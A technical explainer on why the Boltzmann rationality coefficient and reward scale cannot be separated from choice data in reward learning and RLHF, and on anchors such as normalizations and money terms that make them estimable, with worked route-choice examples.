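# Estimating the Boltzmann rationality coefficient together with the reward

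## Why can choices not separate the rationality coefficient from the size of the reward?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. It produces a reward function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The evidence comes mainly in two forms. In the first, a person demonstrates a task, such as driving a car or guiding a robot arm, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In the second, a person compares two robot trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, usually learns from these comparisons.

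The learner needs a model of how a reward turns into choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes IRL as inverting such a model. A model of perfect choice fits real people poorly because they contradict themselves. Researchers commonly make the weaker assumption that people choose better options more often, and the rationality coefficient, β, measures how strongly the reward governs the choice. Researchers often want to know both β and the reward, but choices alone determine only the product of the two.

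### The Boltzmann choice model

In the simplest setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an outcome such as the length of a trip or the smoothness of a motion. The reward weights θ set how much each feature adds, so an option A with features φ_A has reward r_A = θ·φ_A. Much recent work replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, but the argument below applies to both.

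The Boltzmann choice model makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. For a pair of options this gives

P(A over B) = exp(β r_A) / [exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B)]

With β at zero the person flips a coin. When A is better by one unit of reward, the person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The formula is easier to handle as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

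log-odds of A over B = β (r_A − r_B) = βθ·(φ_A − φ_B)

The last bracket is the feature contrast, the difference between the feature values of the two options. Statisticians call the pairwise formula the Bradley–Terry model, and economists call the version for more than two options the multinomial logit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) derives the exponentials in the Boltzmann formula from noisy perception. The person perceives β times each option's reward plus a random error, and takes whichever option looks best. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. Dividing by β puts the error in units of reward, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. So β sets the size of the reward relative to the size of the noise.

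Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reaches the same formula from axioms. The central one is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever else is on the menu. With three or more actions, the ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. The function from value differences to ratios therefore turns sums into products, and if better actions are always likelier, only an exponential can do that. The exponent contains a positive constant, β, and no axiom says how large it is. (With only two actions the argument fails, because any increasing function of the difference would pass. For pairwise comparisons the exact curve remains an assumption.)

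*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the model also assumes every departure from the reward is noise, and so does not account for systematic bias.

In a sequential task an action matters partly for what it leads to. The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected total reward from taking a in s and then carrying on, where each step of delay shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ. Demonstrators in the Boltzmann model choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish two versions, which differ in what "carrying on" means. In the optimal version, the Q-value assumes perfect choices from the next step onwards:

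Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. The entropy-regularized version replaces the maximum with a smooth substitute:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R + γ (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s′, a′)) ]

This second demonstrator maximizes reward plus 1/β times entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices spread over the available actions. Both the one-step and the sequential model are still used. For instance, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies them to a person who is still learning what the reward is. In that paper, β accounts only for the person's failure to optimize. The learning requires a separate assumption that the person's estimate of the reward converges to the true reward.

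The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that the model assigns to the observed choices when it uses that value. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value with the highest likelihood. A prior is a probability distribution over parameter values before observing the data. The posterior is the distribution after observing the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

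### Deriving the scale ambiguity

Take any reward and any β. Multiply every reward by a positive number k and divide β by k. For a pair of options the log-odds become

(β/k)(k r_A − k r_B) = β (r_A − r_B)

which is what they were before. Every choice probability stays the same, and so does the likelihood of any data set, however large. This is the scale ambiguity. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the model. By that standard neither β nor θ is identifiable here, while the scaled weights u = βθ are, provided the questions vary enough. With ten features there are eleven unknowns, and the choices supply ten numbers.

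The same is true of the optimal sequential version. If Q solves the Bellman optimality equation for the reward R, then kQ solves it for kR when k is positive, because multiplying values by k multiplies their average and maximum by k. If β is also replaced with β/k, the demonstrator's behaviour does not change, because (β/k)(kQ) = βQ.

The entropy-regularized version needs more care, since β also sits inside the equation. Multiply both sides by k:

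k Q_soft(s, a) = E[ kR + γ (k/β) log Σ exp((β/k) · k Q_soft(s′, a′)) ]

This is the original equation with kR in place of R and β/k in place of β. Its unique solution is kQ_soft, and multiplying this by β/k again gives βQ_soft, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Changing the reward alone would shift the balance between reward and entropy, and the effect on the Q-values would be more complicated than rescaling.

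Economists already know about this problem. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that data identify only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so analysts commonly set the scale to 1. For sequential choice, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, likewise set the temperature τ, which is 1/β, to 1 and read all rewards in the resulting units. Bierlaire also warns that although the data do not identify the scale, this "does not mean that it does not exist", which matters when someone applies the model.

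### Other rewards that fit equally well

Choices also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward, a limitation that is easy to confuse with their inability to reveal its scale. Adding the same constant to the reward of every option on a menu doesn't change the choice probabilities, because they depend only on differences in reward. Heiss notes both limitations in economic choice models, where the probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to all utilities or multiply all utilities, including their random errors, by a common factor.

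Sequential tasks allow a more general additive change to the reward, called potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, or zero if the task ends there, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the Q-values of all actions in a given state by the same amount, which leaves the choice among them unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward of every step is a special case of shaping if the task never ends. In a task that can end, it can change choices because a bonus per step makes longer episodes more attractive.

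van der Laan and colleagues show how far this freedom goes. Even with the temperature fixed, the logarithm of the demonstrator's own choice probabilities, taken as a reward, reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

The scale ambiguity concerns the reward's unit and is separate from additive ambiguities, which concern its zero, so removing one leaves the other in place. Because Skalse and colleagues prove their results for a given β, their list of what Boltzmann demonstrations leave open does not include rescaling. The list contains potential shaping and shifts of reward among an action's possible results that keep the average reward the same.

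One of their findings is that, if β is known, noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition, including its size, whereas noiseless comparisons, however many, cannot rule out a rescaled reward. The extra information comes from the error rates, because someone who picks the worse option 40% of the time must see a smaller gap in reward between the options than someone who does so 5% of the time. But error rates give this gap only in units of 1/β, so its absolute size cannot be recovered when β is unknown.

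### A worked example

Suppose a person chooses between driving routes with two features, scenery and quiet. When two routes differ only by one unit of scenery, a contrast of (1, 0), the person takes the more scenic one 76.9% of the time. That is a log-odds of 1.2. When they differ only by one unit of quiet, a contrast of (0, 1), the person takes the quieter one 71.1% of the time, for a log-odds of 0.9. Assume enough trials that these percentages are exact. Then u = (1.2, 0.9), and the split between β and θ is open:

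| β | θ (scenery, quiet) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (4, 3) | strong tastes, erratic choices |
| 1 | (1.2, 0.9) | in between |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.3) | mild tastes, steady choices |

Asking the person to choose between new routes does not help, because every row predicts the same choices. For example, every row predicts that the person takes a route with one more unit of scenery and one less of quiet 57.4% of the time, and a route with one more unit of both 89.1% of the time. Choice frequencies far from these figures would be evidence against the Boltzmann model or the additive reward, but would not favour one row over another. The data do show that the person likes both features, and values scenery over quiet in the ratio 4 to 3.

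Even that proportion depends on β being the same for both questions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines a model in which each pair of options has its own multiplier, which represents the person's attention to that pair. Weights of (1, 5), which make quiet five times as important as scenery, then fit the driver's choices exactly, with a multiplier of 1.2 on the first question and 0.18 on the second. If each pair can also have a default, a pull towards one option that is unrelated to reward, any reward fits. The paper concludes that neither a prior, nor a larger reward model, nor more data of the same kind can recover the reward by itself, because the likelihood is the same for all the rival explanations. This also applies to the milder ambiguity in the table, where a prior may favour one row but the choices give no evidence for it over the others.

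### When the split matters

For many purposes, choosing a row is unnecessary. Weights of (4, 3) and (0.4, 0.3) put all routes in the same order, so a planner that maximizes either will choose the same route. Skalse and colleagues state the general principle that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result downstream. Predicting the same driver's next choice of the same kind also requires only u.

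In language-model training, the developer typically maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so the size of the reward does affect the outcome. Pitis points out that only the ratio of the reward's size to the penalty's coefficient matters. Developers tune that coefficient anyway, which compensates for the unknown scale, so a search over both numbers would repeatedly test equivalent settings.

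The size of the reward matters once the reward is compared with something that has its own units, such as money. Suppose the scenic route has a €1 toll and the reward is measured in euros. If β = 1, the driver's observed choices imply that the extra scenery is worth €1.20, so the toll is worth paying. If β = 3, the same choices imply that it is worth only €0.40, so the toll is not worth paying. This problem also arises in the payment design in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), where participants weigh payments against private costs that a central planner wants to learn. The planner must also estimate each participant's β unless it already knows it.

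Comparing people raises the same difficulty. Imagine a second driver whose choices give u = (0.4, 0.3). This driver may care a third as much about scenery and quiet as the first, or care just as much but choose less carefully. Hess and Train (2017) discuss this problem in terms of scale heterogeneity, which means that all of one person's coefficients are larger than another's. Following earlier work by Hess and Rose, they argue that the data do not identify scale heterogeneity separately from other differences between people, although many published papers claim to have measured it.

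Not knowing β matters more when someone adds people's rewards together. Suppose the first driver shares a car with a passenger who dislikes scenery and whose log-odds of choosing the scenic route are −0.6. If both have β = 1, their rewards for the scenic route sum to 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so they should take it. If the driver's β is 3 and the passenger's is 1, the sum is 1.2/3 − 0.6 = −0.2, so they should not.

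An analyst who pools data from several people, or from several kinds of feedback such as comparisons and corrections, needs the relative values of β even when everyone shares one reward. Assuming equal coefficients gives careless answers the same weight as careful ones.

The value of β also affects how much a learner infers from a single new answer. Suppose the learner thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better option by one unit of reward, and the person then picks A. The odds that A is better rise by a factor of exp(β), which is about 1.35 at β = 0.3 and about 20 at β = 3. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses this effect, changing β to weight each comparison by how faithfully it is expected to reflect the true reward.

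### Where the calibration claim comes from

Kaufmann and colleagues write that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward function. Calibration here means collecting choices on a task whose reward the researcher already knows. They consider this infeasible for most tasks. If they are right that calibration is necessary, joint estimation is nearly impossible in practice.

For support they cite *Preselection Bandits*, a 2020 paper by Bengs and Hüllermeier, who also co-wrote the survey. *Preselection Bandits* studies a system that shows a user a shortlist and observes what the user picks. Each option has a utility v, and the chance of picking it is proportional to v raised to a power called the degree of preciseness. Writing this power as β, we have v^β = exp(β log v), so this is the Boltzmann model with log v as the reward. The paper first removes the additive ambiguity, here a constant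 multiplying every option's strength v^β, by setting the largest strength to 1. It then notes that the utilities and the preciseness are "not separately identifiable" and refers the reader to Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice.

The value of β can change which decision is best even when the choice probabilities stay the same. In one of their examples, five options have strengths 1, 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.171, and the system must shortlist three to maximize the expected utility of the user's pick. With β = 1, the best shortlist is the first, second and fifth options, with an expected utility of 0.806 against 0.795 for the top three. The weak fifth option acts as a decoy that makes the best one easier to spot. If β is 2 and the strengths are unchanged, every choice probability is also unchanged, but the utilities become the square roots of the strengths. The top three then score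 higher under their formula, at 0.885 against 0.882.

The citation supports the claim that choices cannot separate β from the reward, but not the claim that only a calibration reward can separate them. The cited passage does not mention calibration. Its remedy is to fix the preciseness at a chosen value, after which the choices determine the utilities. Estimation requires an anchor, meaning any fact or convention that fixes the scale of the reward. A task with a known reward is an anchor, and a known price or a rule about how large the weights may be can also serve as one.

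## How does normalizing the reward make both estimable?

The simplest anchor is a rule that fixes the size of the reward, called a normalization. For example, if a researcher requires the reward weights to have length one, there is only one way to split the scaled weights u into β and θ. The rule requires no extra data, and for the same reason, no choice the person makes can show that it is wrong.

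### Splitting the scaled weights

For a linear reward with d features, each pair of options supplies one equation, in which the log-odds equal u·(φ_A − φ_B). These equations determine u if the feature contrasts span the feature space, meaning that d of them are linearly independent. If the choices are not all coin flips, u also differs from zero. Now fix the length of the reward weights, ‖θ‖, at a known positive number C, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Because u = βθ,

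‖u‖ = β‖θ‖ = βC

so β = ‖u‖/C and θ = u/β.

The result needs both conditions. If the contrasts miss a direction, an analyst can add any amount of weight in that direction without changing any prediction. If every choice is a coin flip, u is zero. A person with β = 0 behaves this way under any reward, so θ remains unknown.

The driver from the worked example has u = (1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5. Different conventions split it differently:

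| Convention | β | θ (scenery, quiet) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights have length one | 1.5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Weights sum to one | 2.1 | (0.57, 0.43) |
| Scenery has weight one | 1.2 | (1, 0.75) |
| Length one, with quiet measured in half-units | 1.28 | (0.94, 0.35) |

All four rows predict the same choices. (The sum-to-one rule works here because the driver likes both features. For someone with u = (1.2, −1.2) the scaled weights sum to zero, and no value of β can make the reward weights sum to one.)

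The last row changes only the units of a feature. Erickson (2020), in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*, proves that dividing a feature by a constant multiplies its fitted coefficient by the same constant. Counting quiet in half-units doubles the feature's values, so its coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Erickson notes that such rescaling is routine in machine learning and harmless for prediction, and gives an exact formula for undoing it. But the length of u combines coefficients in different units, so changing a feature's units changes β even though the driver's behavior is the same. A reported β of 1.5 can therefore be interpreted only if the norm and the feature units are known.

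Normalizing the reward is common in IRL. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, requires reward weights of length one to remove the scale ambiguity and to exclude a reward that is zero everywhere. Many researchers fix β instead. The usual model in preference learning, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, sets β to 1, so the learned reward is u itself. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the temperature is known. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to specify β, and leaves inferring it from demonstrations to future work.

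Fixing the norm of θ adds only one equation, so it can remove only one unknown. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient to represent the demonstrator's attention to it. The data then depend on the products β_i θ_i. With two features, there are four unknowns and only two products, so fixing the norm of θ still leaves one unknown free. The paper avoids this problem by setting each coefficient to either a high or a low level. It uses the high level for features that the demonstrator was explicitly asked to attend to, and tunes both levels on held-out simulated feedback.

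### Blind Inverse Game Theory

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses the norm to construct an estimator with proven error bounds. It studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An observer sees how often each player takes each action and wants to recover both the payoffs and the players' shared temperature, τ = 1/β. Earlier methods of this kind assumed τ was known.

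The players are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each follows the Boltzmann choice model given how the other plays. Let μ(a) be the probability that player one takes action a, and ν(b) the probability that player two takes action b. The payoff to player one is φ(a, b)·θ. Comparing action a with a reference action, numbered 1, gives

θ · Σ ν(b) [φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)] = τ log[μ(a)/μ(1)]

where the sum runs over player two's actions. The left side is θ times a feature contrast, averaged over the opponent's play, and the right side is τ times a log-odds. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 such equations. Stacking the contrasts into a matrix X and the log-odds into a vector y gives

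Xθ = τy

Virk and colleagues call this a bilinear inverse problem because the unknowns are multiplied together. Dividing by τ turns it into an ordinary linear regression for u = θ/τ. Their identification theorem is the span-and-norm result in this setting. Given ‖θ‖ = C, the pair (θ, τ) is unique if and only if X has rank d, the number of features, and y is not zero. y is zero only when both players choose uniformly at random.

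The estimator, normalized least squares, starts by counting how often each action occurs and building estimates of X and y from the frequencies. It then computes the least-squares solution w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and finally sets

τ = C/‖w‖ and θ = τw

With N observed plays, the errors in both θ and τ shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving them takes four times the data. The proof assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability, because the logarithm of a very small frequency is noisy. The error bounds grow as that minimum falls and as the contrasts come closer to missing a direction. The bound for τ also contains a term in τ². The guarantees are therefore weak for nearly perfect players, who almost never take some actions, and for nearly random ones.

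In simulations with ten actions per player, five features and τ = 2, the errors fell almost exactly at the predicted rate. On a log-log plot the slopes were −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for τ, against a predicted −0.5. With 10,000 samples, the authors compared their method with one that takes τ as given:

| Method | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| Normalized least squares, τ estimated | 0.124 |
| τ assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
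| τ assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
| τ assumed to be 4 | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues emphasize that their method matches the one given the true τ, without being given τ itself. But their method was given the length of θ, which the simulation had set to one. The methods in the first two rows each used one true fact about scale, and the two facts were about equally useful. The large errors in the other rows come almost entirely from getting the length of θ wrong. Assuming half the true τ gives weights half as long as they should be, an error of 0.5 before any noise, and assuming twice the true τ gives an error of 1.

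The authors also tested what happens when the assumed norm is wrong. Least squares estimates θ/τ without using C, so an incorrect C enters only in the last step, and the estimate becomes

τ_estimated ≈ τ × (C_assumed / C_true)

The estimated weights are w multiplied by this ratio, so their length changes but their direction doesn't. In games with 20 actions per player, eight features, a true length of 5 and τ = 2, they varied the ratio from 0.1 to 10. The estimated temperature rose in proportion, while the error in direction stayed low. A wrong guess about scale therefore makes the estimated temperature wrong but has little effect on the estimated relative importance of the features. The temperature error can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

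Fixing the norm helps less when the contrasts do not span the feature space. Suppose the driver answers only the question about scenery, so that u = (1.2, q) with q unknown. With weights of length one, β is √(1.44 + q²), which equals 1.2 if the driver does not care about quiet and could be 5 if the driver cares much more about quiet than scenery. The norm therefore gives a lower limit on β but no upper one. For such cases, Virk and colleagues construct a confidence set of all pairs (θ, τ) with ‖θ‖ = C for which Xθ nearly equals τy, where y is computed from the estimated frequencies. With high probability, the set contains every pair consistent with the true frequencies. They need a known upper limit on τ because τ multiplies the sampling noise in y.

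The paper extends the method to Markov games, where actions also change the state. The simulated games had eight states and τ = 1.5, and the errors again shrank at about the predicted rate, even when the observer had to estimate the transition probabilities. Here, however, the norm applies to the weights of the Q-function. Q-values depend on the transitions, the discount factor and τ as well as on the reward, so knowing the size of the reward would not be enough to determine this norm. In this setting, the full-rank condition also rules out features that depend only on the state, because they cancel out of every contrast, and this removes the freedom to shape the reward.

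### Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1

A researcher can also fix the range of the reward. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) does this for people or language models that choose between gambles over a fixed list of outcomes. The reward of a gamble is its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by the probabilities the chooser assigns to them. Setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 fixes the zero and the unit. Helzner proves that, given the expected utilities, choices determine β if at least one menu contains gambles with different expected utilities. β is the log-odds of choosing one such gamble over another, divided by the difference in their expected utilities.

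Under this convention, β is the log-odds of choosing the best outcome over the worst when both are certain. If the driver's worst route has no scenery and no quiet, and the best has one unit of each, β is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. The sum-to-one rule gives the same value, because weights that sum to one give the best route a reward of 1.

The value of β depends on which outcomes are on the list. Adding a route with three units of scenery and one of quiet puts the best route 3 × 1.2 + 0.9 = 4.5 log-odds above the worst. This more than doubles the driver's β, although nothing about the driver has changed. Helzner therefore endorses comparing β only within a design where every problem draws on the same outcomes.

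Helzner also found that identifiable quantities can be hard to estimate. In simulations where the chooser's beliefs and utilities were both unknown, the data gave a precise estimate of β but little information about the beliefs or utilities. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the total number of choices held constant, adding them reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

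### Rewards that sum to one

Many IRL problems assign a separate reward to each state rather than weights to features. In these problems, requiring the state rewards to sum to one does not fix β, although it did for the driver's weights. Suppose a person chooses between two states with rewards (0.8, 0.2) and coefficient β. The log-odds are 0.6β. Rewards of (0.65, 0.35), which also sum to one, give the same log-odds with coefficient 2β, because 0.3 × 2β = 0.6β.

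The same construction works for any number of states. Subtract the average reward, divide what remains by k, and add the average back:

r′ = r̄ + (r − r̄)/k

The sum is unchanged, every difference between states is k times smaller, and replacing β with kβ restores the original choice probabilities. If the rewards must also be non-negative, k has a lower limit, which the example reaches at rewards (1, 0) with coefficient 0.6β. It has no upper limit, since the rewards can approach (0.5, 0.5) while the coefficient grows without bound. The constraint built into a Dirichlet prior, a common distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, therefore does not fix the reward's scale.

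The driver's weights behave differently because the driver's contrasts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), span the feature space. When each state is its own feature, the contrast between two states is always 1 for one, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. Raising every reward by the same amount changes none of the differences between states, so the span condition fails. Fixing the reward's norm does not solve this. Rewards of (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) both have length one, and they produce the same choices if β is five times larger for the first.

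The additive freedom must therefore be removed before the scale is fixed. One can centre the rewards so that they average zero, or set the worst state to zero. This choice also affects β. Centring (0.8, 0.2) gives (0.3, −0.3), which has length 0.42, while setting the worst state to zero gives (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6. Rescaling the reward to length one then multiplies β by 0.42 in the first case and by 0.6 in the second.

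Sequential tasks need more than one such constraint, because potential shaping can shift the values by a different constant in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues handle this with a normalization that picks one reward from all those that produce the same behaviour.

Economists often normalize the reward by giving one action, the outside option, a reward of zero in every period. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, warns that this is harmless in a one-off choice but not in a sequence of choices. In a sequence, it restricts the person's preferences by assuming that the outside option is equally good in every period.

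### When the form of the model fixes the scale

Some models appear to identify β without any anchor, usually because of how they calculate the value of future choices. The standard entropy-regularized model preserves the scale ambiguity because its entropy bonus has weight 1/β, so the same number controls both how noisily the person chooses and how much the person values keeping options open.

If a modeller instead gives the entropy bonus a fixed weight while β varies, multiplying the reward by k no longer multiplies the Q-values by k. For example, in a two-step task without discounting, a person can stop for a reward of 0 or continue to a second choice between a prize worth x and nothing. If the person takes the prize 73.1% of the time after continuing, then βx = 1.

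In the standard model, continuing is worth (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)). The log-odds of continuing are β times this, or log(1 + e) = 1.31, which means continuing 78.8% of the time. This holds for every β, so the decision to continue adds no information about it. With the weight of the bonus fixed at one, continuing is worth log(1 + exp(x)), and the log-odds become

β log(1 + exp(1/β))

This gives 78.8% at β = 1 and 87.5% at β = 2. An observer who trusts the model can now estimate β from how often the person continues.

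Lewbel calls this identification by functional form, where a parameter is identifiable because a function is assumed to have a certain shape, and may not be identifiable without that assumption. The example has this weakness. If the person continues 87.5% of the time, an analyst with the standard model can attribute the excess over 78.8% to a small reward for continuing. The two explanations fit equally well but give different values of β. Lewbel recommends against relying on functional form alone and suggests using it to check estimates that rest on other grounds.

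The ambiguity remains even without the bonus. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), which infers what a foraging animal or person believes and wants, learns a temperature and computes values by averaging over the agent's noisy future choices. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature also doubles these values, so the behaviour stays the same.

Making the entropy bonus more flexible does not fix the scale either. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) learn a reward together with a weight function on the entropy terms, and report better results than earlier algorithms on human and simulated demonstrations. But a person who maximizes reward plus weighted entropy behaves the same way if the reward and the weights both double, so only a restriction on the size of the weights would fix the scale.

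### What a normalization cannot identify

Papers often describe a normalization as "without loss of generality". Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, argues that whether this is true depends on what the researcher then computes. Gao groups together all parameter values that imply the same distribution of data. For the driver, one group contains every pair (β, θ) with βθ = (1.2, 0.9). A normalization picks one member of each group. This choice does not affect quantities that are the same for every member of a group. But the data cannot determine a quantity that varies within a group, so any single value for it comes from the normalization.

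Several useful quantities pass this test:

- choice probabilities, including predictions for new menus
- ratios of weights, such as the driver's 4 to 3 for scenery over quiet
- marginal effects, meaning how much one more unit of a feature changes the probability of a choice

Neither the level of the reward nor a percentage change in it is meaningful, because both depend on where the zero lies. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, which is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins.

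β fails as well, since it takes every positive value within the driver's group. Gao regards a normalization-dependent quantity that researchers report as identified as closer to a negative finding. On that view, the theorem in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* can be read in two ways. If the length of θ is a known fact about the game, τ is a measurement. If it is a convention, τ only restates the length of u. Virk and colleagues assume that the true length is known and then set it to one "without loss of generality", which blurs the difference. Their estimates of direction are sound on either reading.

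Freyberger's *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) defines a restriction as a normalization with respect to a particular quantity if imposing it leaves the possible values of that quantity unchanged. The same restriction can therefore be a normalization for one quantity and not for another. The second driver, for example, has scaled weights of (0.4, 0.3). Requiring both drivers' reward weights to have length one gives them identical tastes, while setting β to 1 for both makes the second driver's tastes a third as strong as the first's. Either rule is a normalization for predicting each driver's choices, but when comparing how much the two drivers care about scenery, each is an assumption that determines the answer.

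One normalization can be worse for estimation than another even when both are equally valid in principle. *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets the scale by treating one reward weight as known, because rescaling a cost function does not change the optimal behaviour. Gao shows that this rule fails as the chosen weight approaches zero. A driver with u = (0.05, 0.9) hardly cares about scenery, the first entry. Fixing the scenery weight at one gives β = 0.05 and θ = (1, 18). If sampling noise changed the first entry to 0.10, as it easily could, the result would be β = 0.10 and θ = (1, 9). If θ is instead scaled to length one, β is 0.90 or 0.91 and the direction of θ barely changes.

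Gao's test also applies to whatever a researcher adds after normalizing, including a prior. A prior centred on β = 1 represents a different belief about the driver depending on whether the weights have length one or sum to one. Sometimes the researcher can't choose the scale by convention. In Lewbel's example of willingness to pay, the reward is a number of dollars, so setting its weights to length one would give the wrong number.

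## What if part of the reward is known in money or other fixed units?

A second kind of anchor is a term of the reward, usually money, whose weight the researcher already knows. If the reward is measured in dollars, as in Lewbel's willingness-to-pay example, an extra dollar adds one unit of reward, so the fitted coefficient on money is β.

### Reading β from the money coefficient

Suppose the driver's first feature is money instead of scenery, so that a contrast of (1, 0) means two routes that are alike except that one is a dollar cheaper. The driver chooses as before, so u = (1.2, 0.9). Money has a weight of one, so β = 1.2 per dollar. Dividing the other coefficient by β gives 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, so a unit of quiet is worth 75 cents to this driver. In general, if feature j has a known weight c, then

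β = u_j / c

provided that c is not zero and the choices identify u.

The arithmetic is the same as when scenery's weight was set to one, but β now has a unit that exists outside the model. Counting quiet in half-units changed β under the length-one rule, but it has no effect here. Switching from dollars to cents changes β from 1.2 for each dollar to 0.012 for each cent, but anyone can convert it back.

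Economists often write the anchor into the formula. A willingness-to-pay model fixes the coefficient of cost at −1 and estimates the other weights directly in dollars:

log-odds = β (w · feature contrast − cost difference)

Here w is what the person would pay for one more unit of each feature. Fitting this model gives the same likelihood as fitting u and then dividing, because the division converts one set of parameters into the other. Other quantities can replace money, such as the effort a person spends correcting a robot. In the extreme case, a calibration task, the whole reward is known.

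A money anchor determines how many dollars something is worth to a person, but not how much the person cares about it. If the first feature is again money, the second driver, with u = (0.4, 0.3), would pay 75 cents for a unit of quiet, the same as the first driver. The first driver's coefficient is 1.2 per dollar and the second's is 0.4. The second driver may be more careless, or may be richer, so that a dollar and a unit of quiet each matter a third as much. Adding the two drivers' rewards in dollars therefore assumes that a dollar matters equally to both.

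### Using payments to estimate β

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* uses this anchor in a setting where the planner controls the money. In its main example, a grid operator pays households to shift their use of electricity. A household's utility is the payment p minus a private cost θ·φ(a), where a is the allocation, meaning how much electricity the household gets. Payments enter with a weight of one, so the log-odds of choosing a over a′ are

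β (p − p′) − βθ·(φ(a) − φ(a′))

The main analysis sets β to 1 for every household, but an appendix estimates it separately for each one. The planner first asks about pairs of allocations with equal payments, so the payments cancel and the answers give the scaled weights βθ. The planner then offers the same allocation twice with different payments, so the costs cancel and only β(p − p′) remains. If the payments differ by one dollar and a household chooses the larger one 76.9% of the time, its β is 1.2 per dollar. Dividing βθ by β gives the cost weights θ in dollars.

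Writing û for the estimated scaled weights and hats for the other estimates, the error in the cost weights has two parts:

θ̂ − θ = (û − βθ)/β̂ + βθ (1/β̂ − 1/β)

The first part comes from the allocation questions and the second from the payment questions. With K questions of each kind, the paper's bound on the error in cost differences shrinks roughly as 1/√K and grows in proportion to 1/β. A household that chooses almost at random has a small β, so it must answer more questions to reach the same error bound.

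The size of the payment difference also matters. If it is tiny, the household chooses almost at random, and if it is huge, the household always takes the larger payment, which shows only that β is not small. Under the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer, the best difference is about 2.4/β, where the household takes the larger payment 92% of the time. For β = 1.2, that is two dollars. A hundred such answers would give an estimate of β with a standard error of about 15%.

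A household can inflate its estimated cost by pretending to be careless when it answers these questions, which lowers the estimated β. The mechanism removes most of the gain from doing this by paying each household the amount by which its participation lowers the others' costs. A household that exaggerates its own cost can therefore lose the work without raising what it would be paid. The paper proves that no pattern of answers gains a household more than the estimation error.

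Asking people to choose between two payments for the same allocation makes the proof simple, but the question is unusually easy. A person who struggles to compare a late laundry slot with a colder room will still rarely pick the smaller payment. The β from such questions would probably be too high for the harder ones, and dividing by it would make the costs look too small. The paper notes that any pair of allocations would work in principle. Varying the payments on real trade-offs, and adding the payment difference to the regression as a feature, would measure carelessness on the harder questions themselves.

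### Estimating altruism and noise from one experiment

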